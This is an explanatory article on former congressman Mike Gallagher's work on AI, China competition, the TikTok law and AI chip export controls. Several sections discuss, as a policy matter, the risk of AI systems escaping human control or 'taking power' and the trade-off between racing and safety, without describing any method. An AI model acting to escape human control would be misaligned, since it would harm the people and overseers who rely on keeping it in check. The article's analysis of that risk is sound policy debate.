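# Mike Gallagher on AI, competition with China and defense technology

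## Gallagher's career and the powers of the two chairmanships

Mike Gallagher (born 1984) is a former Republican congressman from Wisconsin who heads the defense business of Palantir Technologies, which sells data-analysis and AI software to armed forces and intelligence agencies. He sat in the US House of Representatives from January 2017 to April 2024. In 2023 and 2024 he chaired two panels at once, and he did most of his congressional work on AI through them. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, or CCP (the Select Committee), studied the US rivalry with China's ruling party. The House Armed Services Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation (the cyber and innovation subcommittee) dealt with the Pentagon's software, research and AI. The two chairmanships carried very different powers, which largely explains why he used letters to press his case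 on chips but legislation on military AI.

### Before the chairmanships

Gallagher joined the Marine Corps on the day he graduated from Princeton in 2006. He spent seven years on active duty as a counterintelligence and human intelligence officer, a job that involves recruiting sources, questioning detainees and looking for enemy spies. According to *Mike Gallagher*, a biography on the federal Export-Import Bank's website, he deployed twice to Al Anbar Province in Iraq as a commander of intelligence teams and served on General David Petraeus's assessment team at Central Command. He also worked for three years in the intelligence community, with tours at the National Counterterrorism Center and the Drug Enforcement Administration.

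Gallagher came to China late, after learning Middle Eastern languages and being posted in the region. In Schneider's *Rep. Gallagher*, an interview by the host of the ChinaTalk podcast, he calls himself "a recovering Arabist now in charge of the China portfolio". He brought a background in Cold War history to the subject. For his doctorate in international relations, which Georgetown University awarded in 2015, he studied how the Truman and Eisenhower administrations changed strategy. One chapter covered Project Solarium, the 1953 exercise in which Eisenhower had rival teams argue for different policies toward the Soviet Union. Gallagher told Schneider that spending so much time on the 1940s and 1950s inclines him to see parallels in the present, and that he tries not to overstate them. He still finds the "new Cold War" analogy useful, for the differences as well as the similarities.

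After serving in the Marines, Gallagher was the lead Republican staffer for the Middle East on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, then national security adviser to Governor Scott Walker's presidential campaign. He worked briefly for a supply-chain company in Green Bay. In 2016 he won Wisconsin's open Eighth District seat with almost 63 percent of the vote, and he won reelection three times.

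### The Cyberspace Solarium Commission

Gallagher's first major work on technology policy was as co-chair of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which was named after Eisenhower's Solarium exercise. He led it from 2019 to 2021 with Senator Angus King, a Maine independent who sits with the Democrats. Congress created the commission in the fiscal year 2019 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets policy for the Pentagon. The commission was supposed to develop a strategy that both parties could support for defending the country against cyberattacks of significant consequence.

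The commission had fourteen members, according to the two chairmen's testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee: four sitting legislators, four leaders from the executive branch and six outside experts. This was unusual in that people who would have to pass the recommendations, or live under them, helped to write them. The commission published its report on March 11, 2020, after thirteen months of study. CNAS's *The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's Mandate to Fix Congressional Oversight* (2020) counts more than 75 recommendations in it. The strategy behind them, "layered cyber deterrence", combined shaping how foreign states behave, denying attackers any benefit and imposing costs on them.

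The commission's best-known product is the Office of the National Cyber Director. Responsibility for cybersecurity was spread across many agencies, and King often complained that there was no "single throat to choke". The commission proposed a Senate-confirmed director inside the Executive Office of the President, so that Congress could hold one person to account. Congress created the post in the defense authorization act for 2021.

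The rest of the agenda has fared less well. Ma (2025), in *2025 Annual Report on Implementation*, judged that about 35 percent of the original 82 recommendations were fully in place, down from 48 percent a year before. Nearly a quarter of those once complete had lost that status, which can happen when an agency loses staff even if the law remains in place. The report comes from the commission's successor body, which openly seeks more money and staff for cybersecurity. But the same body had reported progress in its earlier yearly reports, and CyberScoop noted that this was the first of the five to find the country going backward.

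### What the Select Committee could do

The House created the Select Committee on January 10, 2023, and Speaker Kevin McCarthy made Gallagher its first chairman. The founding resolution, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 11* (2023), provided that the committee "shall not have legislative jurisdiction" and could take no legislative action on any bill or resolution. Its sole authority was to investigate the CCP's economic, technological and security progress and its competition with the United States, and to submit policy recommendations. It could hold public hearings and otherwise had the powers of a standing committee, which under House rules included the power to issue subpoenas.

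The Select Committee's proposals therefore depended on other committees. Its members investigated, held hearings and voted to adopt a proposal. They then had 30 days to send it to whichever standing committee had jurisdiction, and that committee could take it up, rewrite it or ignore it. Gallagher could introduce a bill himself, as any member can, but it would also go to another committee.

This meant the chairman had to rely mainly on goodwill, which Democrats did not offer unconditionally. In the floor debate, recorded in the Congressional Record's *Select Committee on the Strategic Competition* (2023), Jim McGovern of Massachusetts worried that the panel would push partisan talking points, feed anti-Asian hatred and turn first to military answers. He voted yes anyway. Speaker McCarthy promised that the committee would be bipartisan, and Gallagher asked him to replace "China" with "Chinese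 Communist Party" in its title to separate the party from the Chinese people.

"We don't own legislative jurisdiction," Gallagher told Schneider, so the committee's power came from making a public case, investigating and building coalitions. In *How Rep. Gallagher Would Fix Congress and Beat China* (Schneider and Li-Schwartz, 2023), the first half of their conversation, he called the first task "a pure communications function" because colleagues and voters had to understand why the CCP mattered before they would back even small bills. The second task was to find measures that both parties could accept in a divided government. He hoped for enough "singles and doubles" to add up to something.

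Other Republicans were often the obstacle. Controls on American investment in Chinese technology fell largely to the Financial Services Committee, and Gallagher said that he and its members disagreed dramatically about those controls. He added that on some issues the financial and national security camps disagreed more than he and the Select Committee's senior Democrat did.

The same difficulty was greater with AI chips. The Commerce Department sets export controls, the rules that forbid or license the sale of listed goods and technology abroad, and can tighten them without a new statute. The House Foreign Affairs Committee handles House bills on the subject. A chairman who could not move a bill but wanted an agency to use its existing powers would naturally write to the agency and publish the letter, as Gallagher did repeatedly over chip exports. Such a letter is not binding, but it puts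 pressure on officials, particularly when members of both parties sign it and the sender can call a hearing.

In the same interview, Gallagher complained that Congress had grown lazy and that members preferred to write to the executive branch asking for things Congress had the authority to do itself. A good part of his own chip campaign fit that description, though he had more justification than most members because the House had denied his committee the power to legislate.

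Representative John Moolenaar of Michigan succeeded Gallagher as chairman. The House re-established the panel for 2025 and 2026 with a new investigative jurisdiction, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)*.

### What the cyber and innovation subcommittee could do

Gallagher's other chairmanship, of a House Armed Services subcommittee, drew far less television coverage but gave him a role in writing legislation. The full committee had created the subcommittee in 2021, under a slightly different name, to close the gap between the military's current technology and what it would need. AI was the first example given in the committee Democrats' announcement, *Smith, Langevin Announce New Subcommittee for the 117th Congress*. The subcommittee covered the Pentagon's research and development and its technology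 purchases, except for nuclear weapons, according to the American Institute of Physics guide *House Armed Services Committee*. Mike Rogers of Alabama, who chaired the full committee, gave Gallagher the post for the 2023–2024 Congress.

The subcommittee's power came from the annual defense authorization act. Each year Pentagon officials testify before the subcommittees, and each subcommittee drafts the provisions in its field. The full committee combines and amends the drafts, the House votes on the bill, and negotiators reconcile it with the Senate's version before the president signs it. Congress has passed the act every year for more than six decades, so a provision that survives the negotiations has an unusually good chance of becoming law. Through the act, the subcommittee could order the Pentagon to set up an office, run a pilot program or report on a problem by a fixed date. Between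 bills, it questioned the people who ran the programs, including officials from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which coordinates AI across the Defense Department.

The annual defense authorization bill suited military AI better than it suited chips, because the Pentagon was both the buyer and the agency the subcommittee oversaw. But Gallagher could write only the first draft, and the bill did not provide money. He explained to Schneider and Li-Schwartz that authorizers tell an agency what it may do, while separate appropriations committees pay for it. He called that split a source of "incredible dysfunction" and wanted to fold the appropriators into the policy committees.

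### The TikTok law

One of Gallagher's campaigns from the Select Committee years, against TikTok, led to a law. He had called the video app, which is owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, "digital fentanyl". In December 2022 he and Senator Marco Rubio proposed barring Chinese- and Russian-owned social networks from doing business in the United States, but the bill did not advance. On March 5, 2024 he introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 7521, the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act.

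The Select Committee could not report the bill, so the Energy and Commerce Committee did. The U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 118-417* argued that a hostile government could use apps under its control to collect data on Americans, spy and spread propaganda. It pointed out that American law had restricted foreign ownership of broadcasters for a century but had no equivalent for apps. Cathy McMorris Rodgers of Washington, the chair of Energy and Commerce, brought the bill to the floor on March 13, according to the Congressional Record's *Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2024). She used a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, and the House passed the bill eight days after its introduction.

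The Senate referred the TikTok bill to its Commerce Committee, where it stalled. House leaders then attached a version with a longer deadline to an aid package for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan that few senators wanted to delay. President Biden signed the package on April 24, 2024. The TikTok measure is Division H of U.S. Congress' *Public Law 118-50* (2024).

Thompson Hine's *President Biden Signs Law That Includes Provisions to Ban TikTok* (2024) explains that the law forbids anyone to distribute, maintain or update a "foreign adversary controlled application" within the United States. In practice, this restricts American app stores and hosting firms, not users. An app is exempt after a "qualified divestiture". According to the Department of Justice's *Foreign Adversary Apps*, the president must find that the sale ends the foreign adversary's control and rules out any continuing operational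 relationship with the former owner, including cooperation on the algorithm that picks which videos people see. ByteDance had 270 days, until January 19, 2025, to sell. The president could grant one extension of up to 90 days, on conditions that, according to the law firm Pillsbury, included evidence of significant progress toward a sale and binding legal agreements to complete it.

TikTok sued, but in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), decided two days before the deadline, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the law did not violate the First Amendment. On January 20, 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. He renewed the order several times, well past what the 90-day extension allowed.

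In December 2025, TikTok agreed to move its American business into a joint venture whose investors include Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, as NewsRadio 910 WLTP's *TikTok Signs Deal To Launch New US Joint Venture* (2025) reported. The Chinese government approved the deal, according to Techdirt's *TikTok Deal Done And It's Somehow The Shittiest Possible Outcome* (2025). ByteDance keeps 19.9 percent, just under the 20 percent stake at which the law treats an app's owner as foreign-controlled. By July 2026, government lawyers had concluded that the separate ban on TikTok on federal devices no longer applied either. Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) mocks that conclusion.

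Techdirt, a technology-policy blog, considered the campaign against TikTok a moral panic from the start, so its loaded language deserves some skepticism. The delay is harder to dismiss. The Supreme Court upheld Gallagher's law, but majority ownership changed hands only when the joint venture closed on January 22, 2026, a year after the deadline. Gallagher had told Schneider and Li-Schwartz that the deepest fault in American government was Congress's habit of surrendering power to the executive branch. Yet his own law left the central judgment, whether the sale also severed the operational ties, to the president, who had declined to enforce it.

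### Leaving Congress

Gallagher had left the House before any of this happened. In early February 2024 he voted against impeaching Alejandro Mayorkas, the secretary of homeland security, which angered much of his party. Days later, on February 10, he announced that he would not seek a fifth term. In the November 2023 interview, he had argued for short careers in general. He said the framers of the Constitution meant citizens to "serve for a season" and go home, and he favored term limits to restore that practice.

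On March 22 Gallagher announced that he would resign on April 19, before the end of his term. He stayed one more day to vote for the foreign aid package on April 20. His seat became vacant on April 24, the day Biden signed the package, which included the TikTok law. On May 21 the Chinese foreign ministry imposed sanctions on him for interfering in China's internal affairs.

Puck News and other outlets reported in March 2024, while Gallagher still held both chairmanships, that he was going to Palantir. He started there in June, and the company confirmed the hire on August 22, according to Breaking Defense's *Palantir taps former GOP Rep. Mike Gallagher as new defense business head*. He replaced Doug Philippone, who had led the defense business since 2008. Axios' *Palantir hires China hawk Mike Gallagher* called the position Gallagher's first job in the defense sector. Watchdogs, including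 the Tech Transparency Project in *Inside Palantir's Expanding Influence Operation* (2025), have since criticized how many former officials Palantir hires.

Gallagher presented the move to a private company as a continuation of his earlier work, which he described as defending the country and "preventing World War III". He told Axios that Palantir was a rare technology company "unapologetic in its defense of the West". He remains Palantir's head of defense and is also a distinguished fellow at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank.

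## Gallagher's case for winning the AI competition, and his view of AI risk

Gallagher made his case for winning the AI competition most directly on July 18, 2023, when he opened a cyber and innovation subcommittee hearing on AI in warfare. According to the transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *Man and Machine* (2024), he said he had become convinced of only one thing about the subject: if the CCP won, it would probably use AI "for evil", perfecting its surveillance state and exporting that model around the world, while the free world would "at least have the chance of using it for good".

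### The argument from CCP misuse

Written out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. The United States and China are competing in AI, and one of them can win.
2. If the CCP wins, it will probably use AI for repression at home and export its methods.
3. If free countries win, they may use AI well.
4. Therefore the United States must win.

Gallagher claimed only that democracies might use AI well, which few of his critics would deny. There is more dispute about what the CCP would do with better AI. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data-labeling company Scale AI, testified that China had funded a facial recognition industry and used it to surveil the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China. Wang sold AI services to the Pentagon and had an interest in raising the alarm, but the surveillance of the Uyghurs is well documented.

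The evidence that China is trying to export its system is weaker, and Gallagher was more tentative about this claim. In a late 2023 interview with the Hoover Institution, he said it increasingly appeared to him that Xi Jinping was trying to export "techno-totalitarian control" to prove that it works better. Paul Heer, formerly the top East Asia analyst in US intelligence, thinks Chinese leaders know that imposing their system on other countries would be counterproductive and probably unachievable. But his objection only rebuts the strongest version of the claim, since China could sell surveillance systems to governments that want them without imposing anything.

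A bigger problem is that an American lead would not by itself prevent the abuse. Wang told the subcommittee that Americans had invented the original computer vision techniques and that China then moved ahead in using them. The early American lead did not protect the Uyghurs. To stop repression inside China, the United States would have to keep the technology from the party, which helps explain why Gallagher also campaigned for chip controls. A lead would do more to limit Chinese exports, since other governments would have something better to buy.

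*The Myth of the AI Race*, published in Foreign Affairs, argues that there is no single finish line and that neither country can achieve true dominance. Gallagher's argument can still hold without a finish line, because it could matter who is ahead at a given time. But then "win" means staying ahead indefinitely, which is more expensive and leaves no obvious point at which to slow down.

### "No Substitute for Victory"

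Gallagher's views on AI are part of a wider China strategy, which he set out in an essay with Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration. Foreign Affairs published it in April 2024, shortly before Gallagher left the House. In the opening passage, which the House Select Committee on the CCP posted as *No Substitute for Victory* (2024), they credited President Biden with strengthening alliances in Asia and limiting technology exports, but accused him of squandering those gains for a short-term thaw. They argued that Washington should win the competition instead of managing it.

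Vandenbroeck's *Competition With China To Be Won* reproduces the full essay. Pottinger and Gallagher define victory as a China whose rulers have given up trying to prevail over the United States and whose people are exploring forms of government that do not depend on repression. They disclaim "forcible regime change, subversion, or war", but they also call a China free from communist dictatorship the only workable destination. ChinaTalk's *What's the Endgame for US-China?* observed that to many readers this looked a lot like regime change.

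To get there, they would raise defense spending from about 3 percent of GDP to 4 or even 5 percent, and spend another $20 billion a year for five years to deter an invasion of Taiwan. They would end China's normal trade status, restrict more American investment, and extend export bans like those on chips to quantum computing and biotechnology. They would recruit allies through trade agreements, and ask ordinary Americans to treat the contest as a cold war when deciding, for example, whether to download TikTok.

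Pottinger and Gallagher mention AI once in the essay. They list a new US–China dialogue on responsible AI among the meager results of Biden's diplomacy, and add that Beijing was already using AI to spread fake images and propaganda to Americans. They do not discuss advanced AI as a danger in itself. But they call for the United States to lead in governing dangerous biological research worldwide, so they do not object in principle to global rules for a dangerous technology.

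Their main evidence is historical. They argue that the détente of the 1970s, when Washington tried to draw Moscow into a stable balance, invited Soviet aggression, and that Reagan did better by applying pressure first and negotiating later, once Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power. Gallagher had put the idea more bluntly at Harvard in February 2024. Mao and Patel reported in *Rep. Gallagher Calls for U.S. to 'Wage Cold War' Against China* that he said hot war and surrender would both be much worse than a cold war. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the Select Committee's senior Democrat, replied on the spot that a cold war mentality could cause the country to "trip into something else".

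### The replies and the authors' answer

Foreign Affairs published three replies, together with the authors' response, in *What Does America Want From China?* (Doshi, Weiss and colleagues). Rush Doshi, who had worked on China at Biden's National Security Council, agreed with much of the diagnosis and welcomed the $20 billion fund, but objected to the goal. He argued that Beijing would have little reason to hold back if it concluded that Washington wanted total victory, and that the end of communist rule might not produce a milder China anyway, since in Russia it eventually led to Vladimir Putin. Elbridge Colby, himself a China hawk, made the same point about Putin to Pottinger at a June 2024 debate, according to The Washington Times (2024).

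Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist, and James Steinberg, a former deputy secretary of state, were harsher in *The Perils of Estrangement*. They argued that outside pressure is as likely to strengthen authoritarian rule as to weaken it, and called the expectation that nuclear-armed leaders would simply give up "wishful thinking, not strategy". They also wanted the American and Chinese governments to cooperate on a few shared dangers, including potentially destabilizing new technologies.

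Pottinger and Gallagher answered that the United States was already in a cold war because Xi had started one. They countered Doshi with his own book's finding that China had "repeatedly reneged on its various tactical concessions". On escalation, they relied on the historian Richard Pipes, who held that only failure and worry about its ability to govern would make the Soviet regime less aggressive. They reasoned that a weaker CCP would therefore be easier to deal with. They replied separately to the columnist Fareed Zakaria in The Washington Post's *The high cost of failing to contain China* (2024), complaining that he had considered the risks of confronting China but not the consequences of failing to.

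The quotation from Doshi's book is a good reply to anyone who would trust Chinese promises. The argument from Pipes is harder to reconcile with what Gallagher said elsewhere. In the Hoover interview he cited analysts who expect Xi to move on Taiwan this decade because China's economic and demographic troubles will be most acute in the 2030s. If so, weakness, or the expectation of it, makes the party more dangerous for a time. The two claims are compatible if the danger comes early and the calm later, and the essay does accept higher tension in the short run. But Doshi and Weiss were worried about that early period, which is also when both countries are building their most powerful AI.

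### What Gallagher has said about AI risk

Gallagher made most of his public comments on loss of control, the risk that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop them, during one week in July 2023. On July 12 he and Ro Khanna, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, talked with Elon Musk in a live audio event on Twitter. Musk called AI "a civilisational risk", Anna Edgerton reported. He said China was on "Team Humanity" and that he had warned Chinese officials that a digital superintelligence could take over their country. He said he came away believing that Beijing would work within an international framework of AI rules.

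Gallagher placed the CCP on "Team Genocidal Communism" instead. According to The Washington Times (2023), he asked Musk which other international frameworks China had been constructive in, and predicted that it would use AI in the near term for total control of its people. He cited gain-of-function research, which alters viruses in ways that can make them more dangerous. American experts had favored sharing it with China, he said, and the result was a "pandemic-level disaster". He was assuming that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which remains disputed. In the essay with Pottinger, he wrote only that it may have. By the end of the conversation, all three men agreed that the worst case for AI was unlikely.

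Six days later, in his opening statement, Gallagher quoted a historian of the Korean War on the Western belief that machines must save soldiers' lives. He drew three possibilities from it: AI could make war more destructive, it could spare soldiers from danger, or the machines could "somehow take power" and escape human control. He called these hypotheses and said the hearing would examine all three, but he did not rank them.

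Little of the hearing was about machines escaping control. Khanna mentioned that Musk expected artificial general intelligence, AI with the general abilities of a human, in five or six years. Wang called the concept ill-defined and said predictions about it were often a distraction. He cited AI's trouble with basic math, which current systems no longer have. Klon Kitchen of the American Enterprise Institute called Musk's timeline "aspirational". Haniyeh Mahmoudian, an AI ethicist at the software company DataRobot, also thought it too short but wanted investment in safety research to keep pace with other investment in AI.

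The hearing record also reprints two essays, Wang's *The AI War and How to Win It* and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World*. Andreessen dismisses the fear that AI will kill humanity and names Chinese dominance of AI as the greatest risk. Reprinting an essay does not mean that the chairman agrees with it, but the record contains no essay arguing the opposite.

### Guardrails and regulation

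Gallagher himself raised guardrails at the hearing, mainly as something his constituents asked about. He said the average American understands the need to win but worries about "uncontrolled AI", and that "everyone has seen Terminator". He asked Wang whether the Pentagon's AI ethical principles could be a foundation. The principles require military AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Gallagher suggested getting the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and NATO to agree on them, then gradually bringing other countries into a "free-world framework for AI".

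Wang liked the idea and said the Pentagon now needed a system for testing every AI system it bought against the principles. His company, Scale AI, was building evaluation tools at the time, but the point was sound. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, called the principles "40,000-foot guidelines". Mahmoudian said that staff needed training to apply them, and that "governable" meant human oversight should increase with the risk and machines should make no lethal decisions.

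Gallagher took the same gradual approach to AI law in general. According to Roll Call, he favored "clinical, targeted and iterative" steps over a comprehensive statute and wanted other federal agencies to adopt the Pentagon's principles, while Khanna was open to a comprehensive approach. There is a reasonable case for small steps, since Congress could more easily correct a narrow rule than a sweeping one as the technology changes. The weakness of Gallagher's version is that it starts from the Pentagon's principles, which govern what the military may field but not what private companies may train. Kitchen testified that those companies were developing AI overwhelmingly for commercial uses. Loss of control could begin in a laboratory with no military customer.

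### Whether a shared danger changes the argument

Gallagher compares a world in which the CCP controls powerful AI with one in which free countries do. If a sufficiently capable AI could escape control no matter which country built it, his argument has a gap, because it leaves out the world in which nobody controls it.

Musk's case for cooperation relied on the CCP's self-interest rather than its goodwill. Matt Gaetz, a Florida Republican, summarized it fairly at the hearing: China has as much reason as the United States to keep AI from taking over its government. A party obsessed with control might be especially afraid of a machine it could not control. Gallagher answered with the party's crimes and its record in international bodies. These are good reasons to doubt its promises, but they do not show that it would accept being overthrown by AI. Gaetz put Wang on "Team Gallagher, not Team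 Elon" after Wang said it would be "a stretch" to call the two countries a team, since Beijing's immediate priority was surveillance.

Whether to race depends on how the expected benefit compares with the expected harm. The benefit is how much racing improves the odds that a free country leads, multiplied by how much better that would be than a CCP lead. The harm is how much racing adds to the chance of losing control of AI, multiplied by how bad that would be. Gallagher has argued at length that a CCP lead would be terrible, but he has said very little about how much racing adds to the chance of losing control. Without some estimate of that, his conclusion does not follow, though someone who thinks the danger is negligible can accept his argument as it stands.

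A defender of racing could reply that a lead makes AI safer, because the leading country has time to pause and test. This argument works only if the lead is large. Gallagher has called the US lead "narrow", in an undated Fox Business interview summarized in the Hudson Institute's *US-China AI Competition*. Other estimates vary widely. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent can be heard describing China as "trailing substantially" in Brookings' June 2026 podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*. AEI's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* quotes Stanford researchers who concluded in spring 2026 that China had "nearly erased any US lead". Part of the disagreement is over what to count. Kyle Chan told the Select Committee in April 2026 that the United States would have a decisive advantage if only computing power and the race to general intelligence mattered.

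Since joining Palantir, Gallagher has spoken mostly about keeping the US ahead in AI. In November 2024 he warned against complacency and called AI innovation ultimately a "human problem" of attracting talent, according to Axios' *Palantir defense head rejects complacency in AI race with China* (2024). In June 2025 he argued that the US could not lead in AI without reviving nuclear power, according to an interview summary, TBPN Digest's *Palantir's Mike Gallagher on the nuclear OS deal, NATO strategy* (2025). Palantir had just signed a $100 million agreement with a nuclear construction company. In an undated Fox appearance, *US faces power crisis as AI data centers outgrow electric supply*, he warned that the country could lose "the AI cold war". The published summaries of these appearances mention energy, talent and defense but not loss of control over AI. His public record on AI risk after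 2023 is thin and contains no sign that he has revised what he said to Musk.

### Agreements with Beijing

Someone can be as hawkish as Gallagher about China and still want talks about the most dangerous AI. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI policy official, argued for combining the two in testimony to Gallagher's old House committee in June 2025. He described two races. In the first, for commercial and military advantage, he said the United States should protect its technology, cut bureaucracy and beat China. The second, to build superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, "cannot be won – only survived", he said. For that race he proposed a narrow dialogue with Beijing, and perhaps a deal if the two sides could verify it. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a longer talk, he warned that confusing the two races "invites catastrophe".

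Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat and former Marine who served with Gallagher on the Select Committee, proposed a Geneva Convention for AI in 2023. He told The Cipher Brief that his two main fears were AI that kills without a human decision and AI programmed to ignore the rules that protect civilians. Like Gallagher, he preferred to regulate the most dangerous cases and leave the rest of the industry alone, but unlike Gallagher he thought agreement with adversaries was possible. He pointed to the limits on nuclear weapons and the ban on blinding lasers, weapons that armies could easily build but do not use.

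Gallagher's objection that Beijing breaks its word applies to both proposals, but it is stronger against Moulton's because Beall would sign only what inspectors could check. Drone autonomy is harder to verify than a missile count, because an inspector cannot easily tell whether the software waits for a human to approve a strike, and an operator could change that setting in minutes. Wang and Kitchen told the subcommittee that open-source models were spreading the technology almost everywhere. Limits on the largest training projects look more practical, because those projects need enormous data centers that are hard to hide.

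Pottinger and Gallagher advised building up strength first and waiting for a less hostile Chinese leader. Reagan could wait for Gorbachev because nuclear weapons did not become more capable on their own in the meantime. If Beall is right about superintelligence, waiting for Xi's successor could mean negotiating after the systems that most need limits already exist.

The Trump administration has not waited to discuss AI with China. By September 2026 the president seemed more interested in making deals with China than in confronting it. In Columbia SIPA's *What Does China Want?* (2026), Weiss welcomed this change as an opening. After a summit that month, Washington announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November.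 Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and the Chinese account called for keeping AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

Bessent added that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such commitment in the written statements released after the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026). Musk was right that Beijing would negotiate, but Gallagher doubted whether it would keep an agreement. So far the two governments have published no terms specific enough for either to violate.

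## Restricting China's access to AI chips, cloud computing and American capital

To keep advanced AI out of the CCP's hands, Gallagher built on a rule that the Commerce Department had issued on October 7, 2022, three months before he became chairman. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) cut China off from the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Anyone who wanted to sell the listed chips to China now needed a license, which officials would normally refuse. The bureau, which runs US export controls, said China was using advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens.

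Gallagher supported the rule but thought it had loopholes. He was right about the biggest one, though the bureau eventually adopted a stronger remedy than he had proposed.

### How the A800 escaped the October 2022 rule

The rule covered a chip only if it met two thresholds. The first was a computing power score of at least 4,800. Exporters calculated the score by multiplying the number of operations the chip could perform per second, in trillions, by the bit length, which is the number of binary digits each operation handles. This put different kinds of arithmetic on one scale, so 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both scored 4,800.

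The second threshold was 600 gigabytes per second of interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Developers train large AI models on thousands of chips that constantly pass partial results to one another, so even a fast chip spends part of its time waiting for data if its connections are slow.

The A100, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, reached both. The data sheet from Nvidia (2021) lists 624 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 312 trillion at 16 bits:

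- 624 × 8 = 4,992
- 312 × 16 = 4,992

The sheet also lists figures twice as high for "sparse" calculations, which skip zeros, but the rule counted only ordinary calculations. The A100 was therefore 4 percent over the first threshold. NVLink, its connection to other Nvidia chips, runs at 600 gigabytes per second, which by itself exactly met the second threshold.

Nvidia then made a version for China called the A800. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs*, a guide for server buyers, lists the same computing figures as for the A100 and says the "only difference" is that NVLink runs at 400 gigabytes per second. The chip's connection to the rest of the server adds 64, for a total of 464, which is below the threshold. Since the restrictions only covered chips that reached both thresholds, Nvidia could legally sell the A800 in China with all of the A100's computing power. It did the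 same with its next chip, the H100, calling the Chinese version the H800.

### The July 2023 letter and the October 2023 rule

On July 28, 2023, Gallagher and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the Select Committee's senior Democrat, wrote to ask Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo to lower the 600-gigabyte threshold and "other relevant parameters" far enough to defeat "clever engineering". They also asked her to consider ways of stopping Chinese firms from renting the computing power they could not buy. The full letter is in the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Gallagher, Krishnamoorthi* (2023). In the press release, Gallagher blamed "clever PRC engineering, or creative K Street lawyering", though Nvidia, a Californian company, had done the engineering.

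The bureau revised the rule on October 17. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, the revision dropped the bandwidth test. A chip now needed a license if it reached the old computing threshold or a new one for "performance density", the computing score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. The law firm Baker McKenzie explained that the density test was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match one restricted chip. The bureau also added a lower tier for weaker chips. That tier started at a score of 2,400, or 1,600 for denser designs, according to Export Compliance Daily.

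Dropping the bandwidth test closed the gap more firmly than lowering its threshold would have. If Commerce had cut the threshold to 300, Nvidia could have sold the same chip with its connections slowed to a combined 299, and Chinese engineers could have made up some of the lost speed with better software. Under the new rule, a chipmaker could avoid the controls only by giving up computing power, which Washington wanted to deny China. The A800, at 4,992, was no longer exempt, and Lenovo had withdrawn it by October 26.

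A Reuters story carried by Malay Mail (2023) described the lawmakers' approach as even tighter than the test officials were considering, which was based on processing speed alone. On chips, the officials' test looks tighter. If a product must meet two conditions to be restricted, removing one restricts every product that relaxing it would, and more. Reuters would be right only if the lawmakers wanted bandwidth to be a separate ground for refusing a sale, and they did not say so. They did go further than the officials on cloud computing.

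The same story also gives reason not to credit the letter with the result, since officials had been discussing the simpler test in June, a month before Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi wrote. The Bureau of Industry and Security attributed the change to public comments, new technology and its own analysis. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) adds that the bureau worked extensively with its technical advisory committees on the thresholds. The letter may still have helped officials resist the chief executives of Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm, who had come to Washington the week before to discuss China policy, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

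Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, for the new limits. It scored 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which the lower tier began. This time Nvidia had to give up more than half of the A800's computing power, but the H20 kept fast memory and a fast link and was good at running already trained models.

| Chip | Computing score | NVLink speed (GB/s) | Under the 2022 thresholds | Under the 2023 thresholds |
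|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Not restricted | Restricted |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not restricted | Not restricted |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | Restricted | Restricted |

### Cloud computing

Gallagher's other request, to restrict Chinese companies' access to cloud services, took much longer. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could rent one in a foreign data center. In October 2023 the bureau extended its licensing requirements to the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies, but it only asked for public comments on cloud services.

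The Bureau of Industry and Security acted on remote access in November 2026, more than three years after the letter. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. The rule requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also adds license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because buyers there might pass chips on. The law firm says the rule took effect on November 19, but Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported a 90-day delay.

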